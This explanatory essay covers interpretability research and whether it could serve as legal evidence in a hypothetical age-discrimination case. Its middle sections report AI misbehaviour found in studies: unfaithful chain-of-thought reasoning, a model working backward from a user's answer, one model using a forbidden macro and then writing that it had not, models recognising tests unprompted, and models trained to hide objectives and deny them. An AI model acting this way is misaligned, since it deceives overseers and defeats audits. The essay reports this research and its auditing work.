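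The labels are interpretations and can be wrong. Parkhamchuk and Payne found in *Automating interpretability with agents* that the labels from one automated tool failed 38 percent of the time, for example because they were inaccurate or hard to read. Human experts' labels scored lower than the tool's on one test, 58 percent compared with 84, although this may partly reflect the limits of the scoring.

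To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers turn it up or down while the model is running and see what changes. The engineers who ran New York's DNA software with and without its hidden function did much the same thing.

### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined these techniques to trace individual answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. In one example, they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

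The team first built a replacement model, which imitates the original but uses 30 million features in place of its neurons. The imitation is imperfect, so the team added a correction wherever the two models differed. The team also copied the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method.

The researchers then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a network of features joined by arrows. They removed the weak connections and grouped features with similar meanings. In the graph for this prompt, the "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, the word "capital" activated features for naming a capital, and the two groups together led to "Austin".

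An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how the original model works. The team tested it by intervening in Claude itself.

| Change inside the model | What it then wrote |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" features | Sacramento |

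The researchers took the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland and swapped them into the Dallas prompt, and the model answered with the capital of California. This is the best evidence that the model used an intermediate step, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce that answer. But the graph also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model was using a shortcut at the same time, and its original answer had more than one reason even though the question was simple.

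### How often the tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues judged that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successes. Even in those examples, the graph captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method also doesn't explain the attention patterns it copies, so it can show that the model used a piece of information but not why the model attended to it.

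Tracing also takes time. A trained researcher can often spot the key steps in under ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, but checking that picture with interventions takes longer. This much work is practical for one disputed answer but not for every application a bank receives.

The replacement model may also reach the right answer through steps the original model doesn't use. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested Lindsey and colleagues' type of replacement on a toy model whose workings were already known. The replacement could turn a computation with several steps into a sum of single steps and still match the toy model's behaviour. Preliminary evidence from real language models suggests that two versions of the technique sometimes give sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Data scientists had the same problem with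 conflicting explanations from SHAP and LIME. Interpretability researchers have a better way to settle such a disagreement, because they can change the disputed step in the original model and see whether the answer changes.

The one-quarter figure is a baseline from March 2025 for one model and one set of tools. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode have since replicated and extended the work in a joint project, which includes a discussion by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath.

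### Can the model's own reasoning be trusted?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, is much easier to read than an attribution graph, and a lender could save it. But the model produces it in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that it describes the computation behind the answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, they found that the model's explanation of its method didn't match its computation. Inside the model, one group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another calculated from the final digits, 6 and 9, that it ended in 5. Together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The model probably learned to add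 and to explain addition in separate ways, and its explanation imitates those in its training data.

In a more worrying example, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5. The prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote down 0.8 for the cosine as if it had calculated it, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, since 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its written reasoning to reach the new one. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the answer, and a wrong suggestion did not change its result.

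Other researchers test written reasoning without opening the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with a planted hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint:

acknowledgment rate = influenced answers that mention the hint ÷ all influenced answers

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. These reasoning models still left out many cues. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, acknowledged hints only 39 percent of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test and reported a rate of 74.8 percent.

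The higher figure may come from differences between the tests, so it doesn't show that written reasoning has become more honest. *Lie to Me* reports that it used more explicit hints, that it defined acknowledgment more broadly, and that the model's host may have updated the model between the tests. Even so, about one in four answers influenced by a hint didn't acknowledge it.

These experiments work because the researchers know what they planted. If a language model refuses a loan after reading the borrower's letter, nobody knows beforehand which sentence to look for in its reasoning. Even a reason that appears there may have had little effect on the decision.

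### Putting activations into words

Since 2025, researchers have developed tools that describe activations in ordinary language, so an investigator can read a paragraph instead of a graph. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation and a second copy to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Descriptions received a higher reward when the reconstruction was more accurate.

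The team measured success as the share of the variation in activations that survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

The finished tools recovered 60 to 80 percent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced this share only slightly, so most of the information was in the words' ordinary meaning rather than in a private code the tools had developed.

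In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the tool's descriptions of the model's activations. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when the team added a random change of the same kind.

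Without the formula, the model always gave an odd number, so its outputs alone showed that the formula mattered. The intervention showed more specifically that the model's answer depended on an internal representation of even numbers as rewarded.

The tool has also helped find the source of a fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions referred to the user's supposed native language well before the model began to answer in it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some with the prompt translated into English but the answer left in the original language.

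The descriptions contain many errors, including quotations that appear nowhere in the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several tokens. An investigator can check a quotation against the text, but can't check a statement about the model's reasoning that way. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation.

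An activation oracle is a related tool that answers an investigator's questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret, such as a particular word, and they could often retrieve it. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by ten percent. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) adds that current oracles don't give auditors a measure of confidence in each answer, and tests ways to estimate one.

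### Does the model register that it is being tested?

Anthropic has used the new description tool in safety checks before releasing models and has published some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In one training task, the instructions forbade Claude Mythos Preview from using a macro, a kind of programming shorthand. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations mentioned misleading a grader, which the model's written output never did.

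The tool also picks up signs that a model has recognised a test. This matters because a model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26 percent of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark and in 16 percent of tests for destructive actions while coding. The model never voiced any suspicion in the destructive-action tests. The signs appeared in less than 1 percent of real conversations on Anthropic's website.

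Nobody can check these figures directly against what the model had represented internally. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked them indirectly. The signs generally became less common when they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, and more common when they artificially strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing tests, but 26 percent should not be read as the true rate. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, the tool found signs less often than the model's responses openly stated a suspicion of being tested, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

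*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used an activation oracle for the same purpose in November. It asked the oracle whether the model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then repeated the question with the two options reversed, because their order could influence the answer.

### The search for a hidden objective

These tools would be most useful to an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model. In 2025, Marks and colleagues simulated that situation with an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a secret objective and other groups try to discover it.

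The secret objective concerned reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues wrote documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on the documents, then taught it to exploit 47 of the faults without revealing it. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

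*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that four human teams investigated the model. Several found the objective but relied heavily on samples of the training data, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The team without access to the data failed. With so few teams, differences in skill could also explain the result.

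AI agents can play the same game many times, which makes comparisons more reliable. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13 percent of the time. Agents often fixated on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 percent. The researchers had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

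| Auditor | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams, 2025 | Included training data | Several found the objective |
| Human team, 2025 | No training data | Failed |
| One AI agent, 2025 | Conversation, training data and interpretability tools | Won 13% of the time |
| Many AI agents, pooled, 2025 | The same | Won 42% of the time |
| AI agent, 2026 | Description tool, no training data | Won 12–15% of the time |
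| AI agent, 2026 | Other tools, no training data | Won less than 3% of the time |

The agents ran on different models in 2025 and 2026, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The 2026 results still show that an auditor can sometimes find the objective without the training data, which nobody had reliably managed before. Earlier interpretability tools had helped mainly when researchers trained them on the same documents as the model, so they may have been just a way of searching those documents.

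Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built the new tool from a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned about the invented study. When the tool described an activation, it may have drawn partly on that knowledge rather than only on the activation. This matters a good deal to an auditor who wants to know what caused a particular answer, though little to one who only wants to find the objective.

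Tools that need no access to a model's internals did better in a broader comparison. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or arguing against AI regulation, and to deny it when asked. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It identified the behaviour about 37 percent of the time through conversation alone, and more than half the time with the best tools, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts.

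Activation oracles were the most useful of the tools that read a model's internals. In one group of models, they raised the agent's success at finding opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 percent, but they did not match the best prompting tools overall. Even with better access, the agent still had an expertise gap. It often had the evidence it needed but failed to use it, either because it returned to ordinary conversation too soon or because it could not tell a real clue from noise.

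Some interpretability researchers have similar doubts about their field. Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) that researchers should judge their work by what it enables people to do, since much of it has had little practical effect. Many studies examine simplified tasks, such as choosing a single next token, and prompting or further training often changes a model's behaviour more effectively than interpretability methods do. They still think that testing a model from outside cannot fully establish what it is optimising for.

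### What the evidence can prove

Researchers can sometimes prove that a particular internal representation contributed to an output, but they cannot yet list everything that did. Suppose a language model refuses a loan to a borrower whose letter mentions her divorce. A researcher with access to the weights could suppress the features related to divorce and run the model again. If the refusal became an approval, the divorce mattered. If it didn't, the same information might still have reached the decision by another route, like the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". Deleting the sentence about the divorce from the letter would be an easier test, but it would not show what the model had inferred from that sentence.

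Claims about a general tendency need evidence from many prompts. Lindsey and colleagues collected some evidence of this kind from the model in the auditing game, whose objective they already knew. A feature that represented the faults of reward models was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one when they kept the same questions and removed the conversational format.

The feature and others like it also affected what the model wrote. One of the invented faults was a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features cut the probability that the model would begin such a verse from about 48 to 12 percent. Asked about law schools, the model then advised calling the emergency services in 6 percent of its answers, down from 42 percent. But its habit of recommending chocolate depended more on a separate mechanism learned during training.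 Finding one cause of a tendency therefore doesn't rule out others.

The absence of a mechanism is the hardest thing to establish. Lindsey and colleagues write that if their methods found no problem, this would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe, because they could easily have missed one. The auditing game gives a rough idea of how modest. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden objective, and that an audit finds 15 percent of them and raises no false alarms. It would catch 15 models and clear 985, of which 85 would still have a hidden objective. A model that passed would have an 8.6 percent chance of having one, down from 10 percent. With the pooled agents' 42 percent success rate, the chance would be 6.1 percent.

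The more direct test that Casper and colleagues suggested, checking whether information is missing from a model's activations, is only as reliable as the detector. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that training an oracle further on the activations of a model with a secret could make it worse at detecting that secret. An auditor who tried to specialise the tool this way might therefore wrongly conclude that the information was absent.

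## Which legal remedies does interpretability research make feasible?

The researchers who traced Claude's answers chose their own prompts and had the model's weights. Someone with a grievance usually can't choose the prompts and doesn't have the weights. Suppose a 58-year-old accountant applies for a job. The employer uses a language model rented from a provider to rank all 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications. The model ranks her 212th. Her résumé gives no date of birth, but it says she graduated in 1990, and she suspects that the model marked her down for her age. US federal law protects applicants aged 40 and over from age discrimination.

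She could ask for an explanation, a regulator could order an audit, or a court could hear from an expert. A legislature could also have kept models that nobody can interpret out of hiring altogether. What anyone can find out depends on their access:

| Party | Access | What it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her résumé and whatever the employer tells her | Very little, unless she knows which model and prompt the employer used |
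| Employer | The prompt, all the applications, and the ability to run the model | Whether older applicants rank lower, and whether changing a date changes her rank |
| Provider | The weights and activations | Whether the model infers age, and whether that affects its output on a given prompt |
| Auditor | Whatever a contract or law provides | Potentially all of this, if both companies cooperate |

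The employer holds the prompt and the applications, and the provider holds the weights, so neither can fully examine her ranking alone. Evidence can also be lost if a provider updates or retires a model before anyone examines the version that made the decision, as Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*.

### An explanation for the applicant

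To explain her rank, the employer would have to tell her which facts in her application lowered it. The employer can find out much of this without interpretability research. For example, it can delete the graduation year and rerun the ranking, many times if the output varies. If she reaches the top 20 in 4 of 100 runs with the year and in 30 of 100 without it (invented figures), the year lowered her chances.

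If the two figures are about the same, the model may still have penalised her age. It could have inferred it from a first job in 1991, or from accounting software that went out of use decades ago. Deleting every such clue would also delete much of her experience, so the employer would in effect be testing a different applicant.

Interpretability research could help test whether a résumé-ranking model used an applicant's age. Researchers would first have to find the model's internal representation of age, using other people's résumés. They would then neutralise that representation while the model read her unaltered résumé. If her rank rose, and did not rise after an unrelated internal change of the same size, that would be good evidence that the model had used her age.

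The philosophy paper *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) sets a similar standard for treating a model's statements about itself as evidence. It requires researchers to identify the internal state independently of the statements it is supposed to explain, and to intervene on that state while keeping the prompt fixed. The reason the model gives for ranking her 212th, such as "limited recent experience", does not meet that standard.

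Hiring experiments give reason to distrust such statements. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet reversed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. Neither race nor gender appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of these résumés.

### An audit for a forbidden factor

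Paired résumés let an auditor with black-box access test for some kinds of discrimination. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used 24,024 pairs that were identical except that one name suggested a Black candidate and the other a white candidate. Age is harder to test this way, because a 58-year-old and a 30-year-old can't plausibly have the same work history. New York City's mandatory audits of hiring software don't cover age.

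Karvonen and Marks show what weights could add, although they tested race and gender and not age. Their method has three steps, here adapted to age:

1. Run the model on many applications from older and younger people, and average its activations for each group.
2. Take the difference between the two averages. After some rescaling, this gives a direction, u, along which the model's activations differ by age.
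3. Whenever the model reads an application, move its activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose older applicants average 4 along this direction and younger ones 2, so the midpoint is 3. Applications that measure 4.5 and 1.8 would both move to 3. If the older applicants then rank higher, the model had been using something along that direction against them.

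In the experiments, four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) showed little bias on simple prompts that told them not to discriminate. All four became biased when the researchers added realistic details about an employer. Mistral Small's gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, in favour of Black candidates. Neutralising race and gender inside the models brought the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. This also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at a candidate's race, though the researchers had derived the direction representing race in the models from a separate set of texts. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

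An auditor therefore needs the employer's actual prompt, since a model that passes with a generic prompt may fail with the employer's. Once researchers have found the direction, applying it takes little work, so it is practical to use for all 400 applicants, unlike an attribution graph.

The main difficulty with age is that older applicants usually have more experience, so the direction may represent both age and experience. An auditor could check by applying the edit to applicants of the same age. If their ranking shifted with their experience, the edit was removing more than age. A successful edit would also give the employer a less discriminatory way to rank people. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that the existence of such an alternative matters in several areas of anti-discrimination law, although the US Supreme Court has not required employers to adopt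 one in age cases.

Searching for a hidden objective, such as a preference for people likely to accept low pay, is much less promising, because AI agents often missed the planted one in the auditing game. A law could reasonably require a test for each protected characteristic, but a certificate that a model has no hidden objective would provide very little assurance at present.

### Getting the evidence for a lawsuit

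If the accountant sues, her expert first needs something to examine. Cen and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which a company demands that a claimant justify access to its system, even though the justification depends on information only the company has. They found that courts refused to order disclosure of TrueAllele's code in 21 of the 24 proceedings where a party asked for it. The accountant would also be suing the employer, and a provider that isn't a party to the case has stronger protection against disclosure.

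The employer might also argue that the recruiter made the decision. Cen and colleagues describe similar defences from the insurer State Farm and from UnitedHealth. The argument would be weak here because the recruiter never saw her application.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges, which is not yet law. The judge first asks whether the claimant lacks the evidence to prove her case now but could prove it with the company's access. Next, the judge compares what she requested with the minimum needed to reproduce the basic elements of her claim. The test favours her request if

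benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access

Finally, the company may offer a substitute that serves her purpose equally well. It may even refuse access and let the judge or jury draw an unfavourable conclusion.

In a hiring case, they think the minimum might be the ability to query the model, the employer's prompt and perhaps a sample of applications. In their copyright example, they expect a request for the weights to fail because the extra benefit may be small compared with the risk. That reasoning seems right for a claim that paired résumés could settle. The accountant has a better argument for access to the weights, because queries may not separate her age from her experience. She could reduce the risk by asking that her expert run the tests on the provider's computers.

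Such arrangements can go wrong. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, the company gave news publishers two virtual machines on which to search its training data. After the publishers had done more than 150 hours of work, their programs and results on one of the machines were deleted, and each side blamed the other.

### Would a court admit it?

In US federal courts, expert testimony must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering it must show that, more likely than not, it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts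 it. Some states instead use the *Frye* test of general acceptance.

The neutralisation test is probably the interpretability evidence most likely to be admitted, since it examines the model, prompt and résumé at issue and the employer's expert can repeat it. It also fits the legal question, because an applicant who alleges intentional age discrimination under federal law must show that the employer would have decided differently but for her age. Even a perfect result would show only that she would have reached the recruiter, not that she would have got the job.

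The weak point of evidence from tests of a model's internals is the error rate, since a method that worked for race and gender in four models may not work for age in a fifth. Orgad and colleagues say that interpretability lacks agreed standards. Written descriptions of activations would be much harder to admit as evidence, because they sometimes contain invented details. For now, an expert would do better to lead with paired résumés and outcome statistics and use internal tests as support.

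No court is known to have admitted interpretability evidence about a language model's decision, and no regulator or technical standard is known to have required it. The cases Cen and colleagues reviewed were mostly about code, training data, user logs and validation studies. The European Commission could produce such evidence by using its power to evaluate general-purpose models, but whether it will is unknown.

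### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when a human expert relies on AI, but it is less clear what applies when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert. For instance, the employer might have a personnel manager who knows nothing about the model present its assessment as proof that the accountant was less qualified.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

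Commenters disagreed about whether the rule was needed. In testimony published by U.S. Courts (2026), one witness reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which a party tried to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage the practice, but the law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports.

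On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to advance it. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence and requires advance notice to the other side. An expert must ordinarily explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge may accept other proof in exceptional circumstances.

The draft's explanatory note addresses intrinsic opacity. If nobody can explain how an AI system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the system has a low error rate, so the note would not require anyone to interpret a model. Under the note, judges should also consider whether independent evaluators and the opposing side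 have access to the system, which Pickett had to fight for in New Jersey.

The rule may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether a rule was needed. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that represents corporate defendants, asked the committee to consider whether anyone can properly challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* had described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario's rule-makers are going ahead with civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules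 on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

If Rule 707 fails, Rule 702 would still govern the accountant's own expert. The accountant would mainly lose a clear ground for objecting to the employer's unexplained output.

### A duty to use interpretable models

Interpretability research would have to achieve more to support a law requiring interpretability before use than to support any lawsuit. An expert witness has to explain one ranking after the fact, while a provider seeking approval would have to show in advance that people can understand the model's decisions about applicants it has not yet seen. The regulator would also need a definition of "understand" specific enough that a model could fail to meet it.

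Current methods can't support that for language models, because the leading tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. If such a law were passed and strictly enforced today, employers would have to rank people with something like a scorecard, as Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. That may be a good policy for hiring, but it wouldn't depend on interpretability research.

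A narrower duty is more realistic. It could require providers to keep each version of a model used for hiring, test whether it uses listed characteristics such as age, and publish how often the test fails. It could also require deployers to keep their prompts and rankings for as long as a rejected applicant can sue. Keeping records would be useful immediately, even if the internal tests proved poor.

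### Who could use the new methods

When nobody could interpret much in a language model's weights, outsiders lost little by not having them. Each interpretability method that works lets an expert with the weights find out something that used to be intrinsically opaque, so a provider that withholds them now keeps more from outsiders than it used to. For such findings, the remaining obstacles are expertise and secrecy. Most methods need the weights and activations, and according to Orgad and colleagues they also require a deep understanding of model internals and familiarity with specialised software.

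This conclusion depends on what the accountant's lawyer needs to show. If changing the name on a résumé reveals the discrimination, she only needs to query the model, and secrecy about the weights doesn't hinder her. Access to the weights matters more when the suspected factor is correlated with legitimate ones, as age is with experience.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle when a model's weights are open. If the employer had used Mistral Small, a university laboratory could download it and look for an age direction without asking anyone's permission. The result might give the accountant the preliminary evidence she needs to escape the Catch-22. Similarly, flaws that experts had found in the published code of New York's DNA software supported Pickett's request for TrueAllele's code.

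But she would still need an expert, and she would first have to learn which model the employer used and whether anyone had trained it further. She would also need the prompt, because in Karvonen and Marks's experiments, details about the employer were enough to make an apparently fair model biased. With an open-weight model, the important secrets therefore belong to the employer, not the provider. A court can deal with these secrets more easily, because a prompt fits on a few pages and disclosing it under a protective order puts no expensive model at risk.

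### Is an explanation enough, and who checks it?

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018) that someone can know how a model decides without knowing whether the decision is justified. A model is "inscrutable" if people can't follow its rules, and "nonintuitive" if they can follow the rules but can't see why those rules make sense. Interpretability helps with the first problem. For the second, Selbst and Barocas wanted developers to document the choices they made when building the model.

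Suppose an expert shows that the model ranked the accountant lower because she had gained no new qualification for ten years. Even if the explanation is correct, it doesn't establish whether recent qualifications predict good work, or whether the criterion unfairly excludes older people. Answering these questions requires evidence of how past employees performed and why the employer uses the model.

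The objection has less force when the law forbids the factor itself. If the expert shows that the model lowered her rank because it inferred that she was 58, she has evidence of what the law generally prohibits. If the employer may use the factor, knowing it at least lets her ask the employer to justify it.

Verifying the provider's results is harder, because the provider controls the weights and has an interest in the outcome. It could report that neutralising age changed nothing when it had used a poorly chosen direction or tested a different version of the model. But a claim about an intervention is easier to check than a post hoc ranking of factors, because someone else can repeat the test and compare the results.

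A court-appointed expert could choose the résumés and watch the provider run them. The expert could also ask for a second copy of the model, deliberately trained to penalise older applicants, and see whether the provider's method detected the bias. If it didn't, its failure to find bias in the original model would be little evidence that the original was unbiased. A cryptographic commitment, made when the employer began using the model, could prove that the provider had not substituted another version.

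These checks would cost money, and some would need a court order. Without them, a provider's admission that its model used age deserves more weight than a denial, because the provider has little reason to invent evidence against itself, and a denial is reliable only if the provider searched thoroughly.
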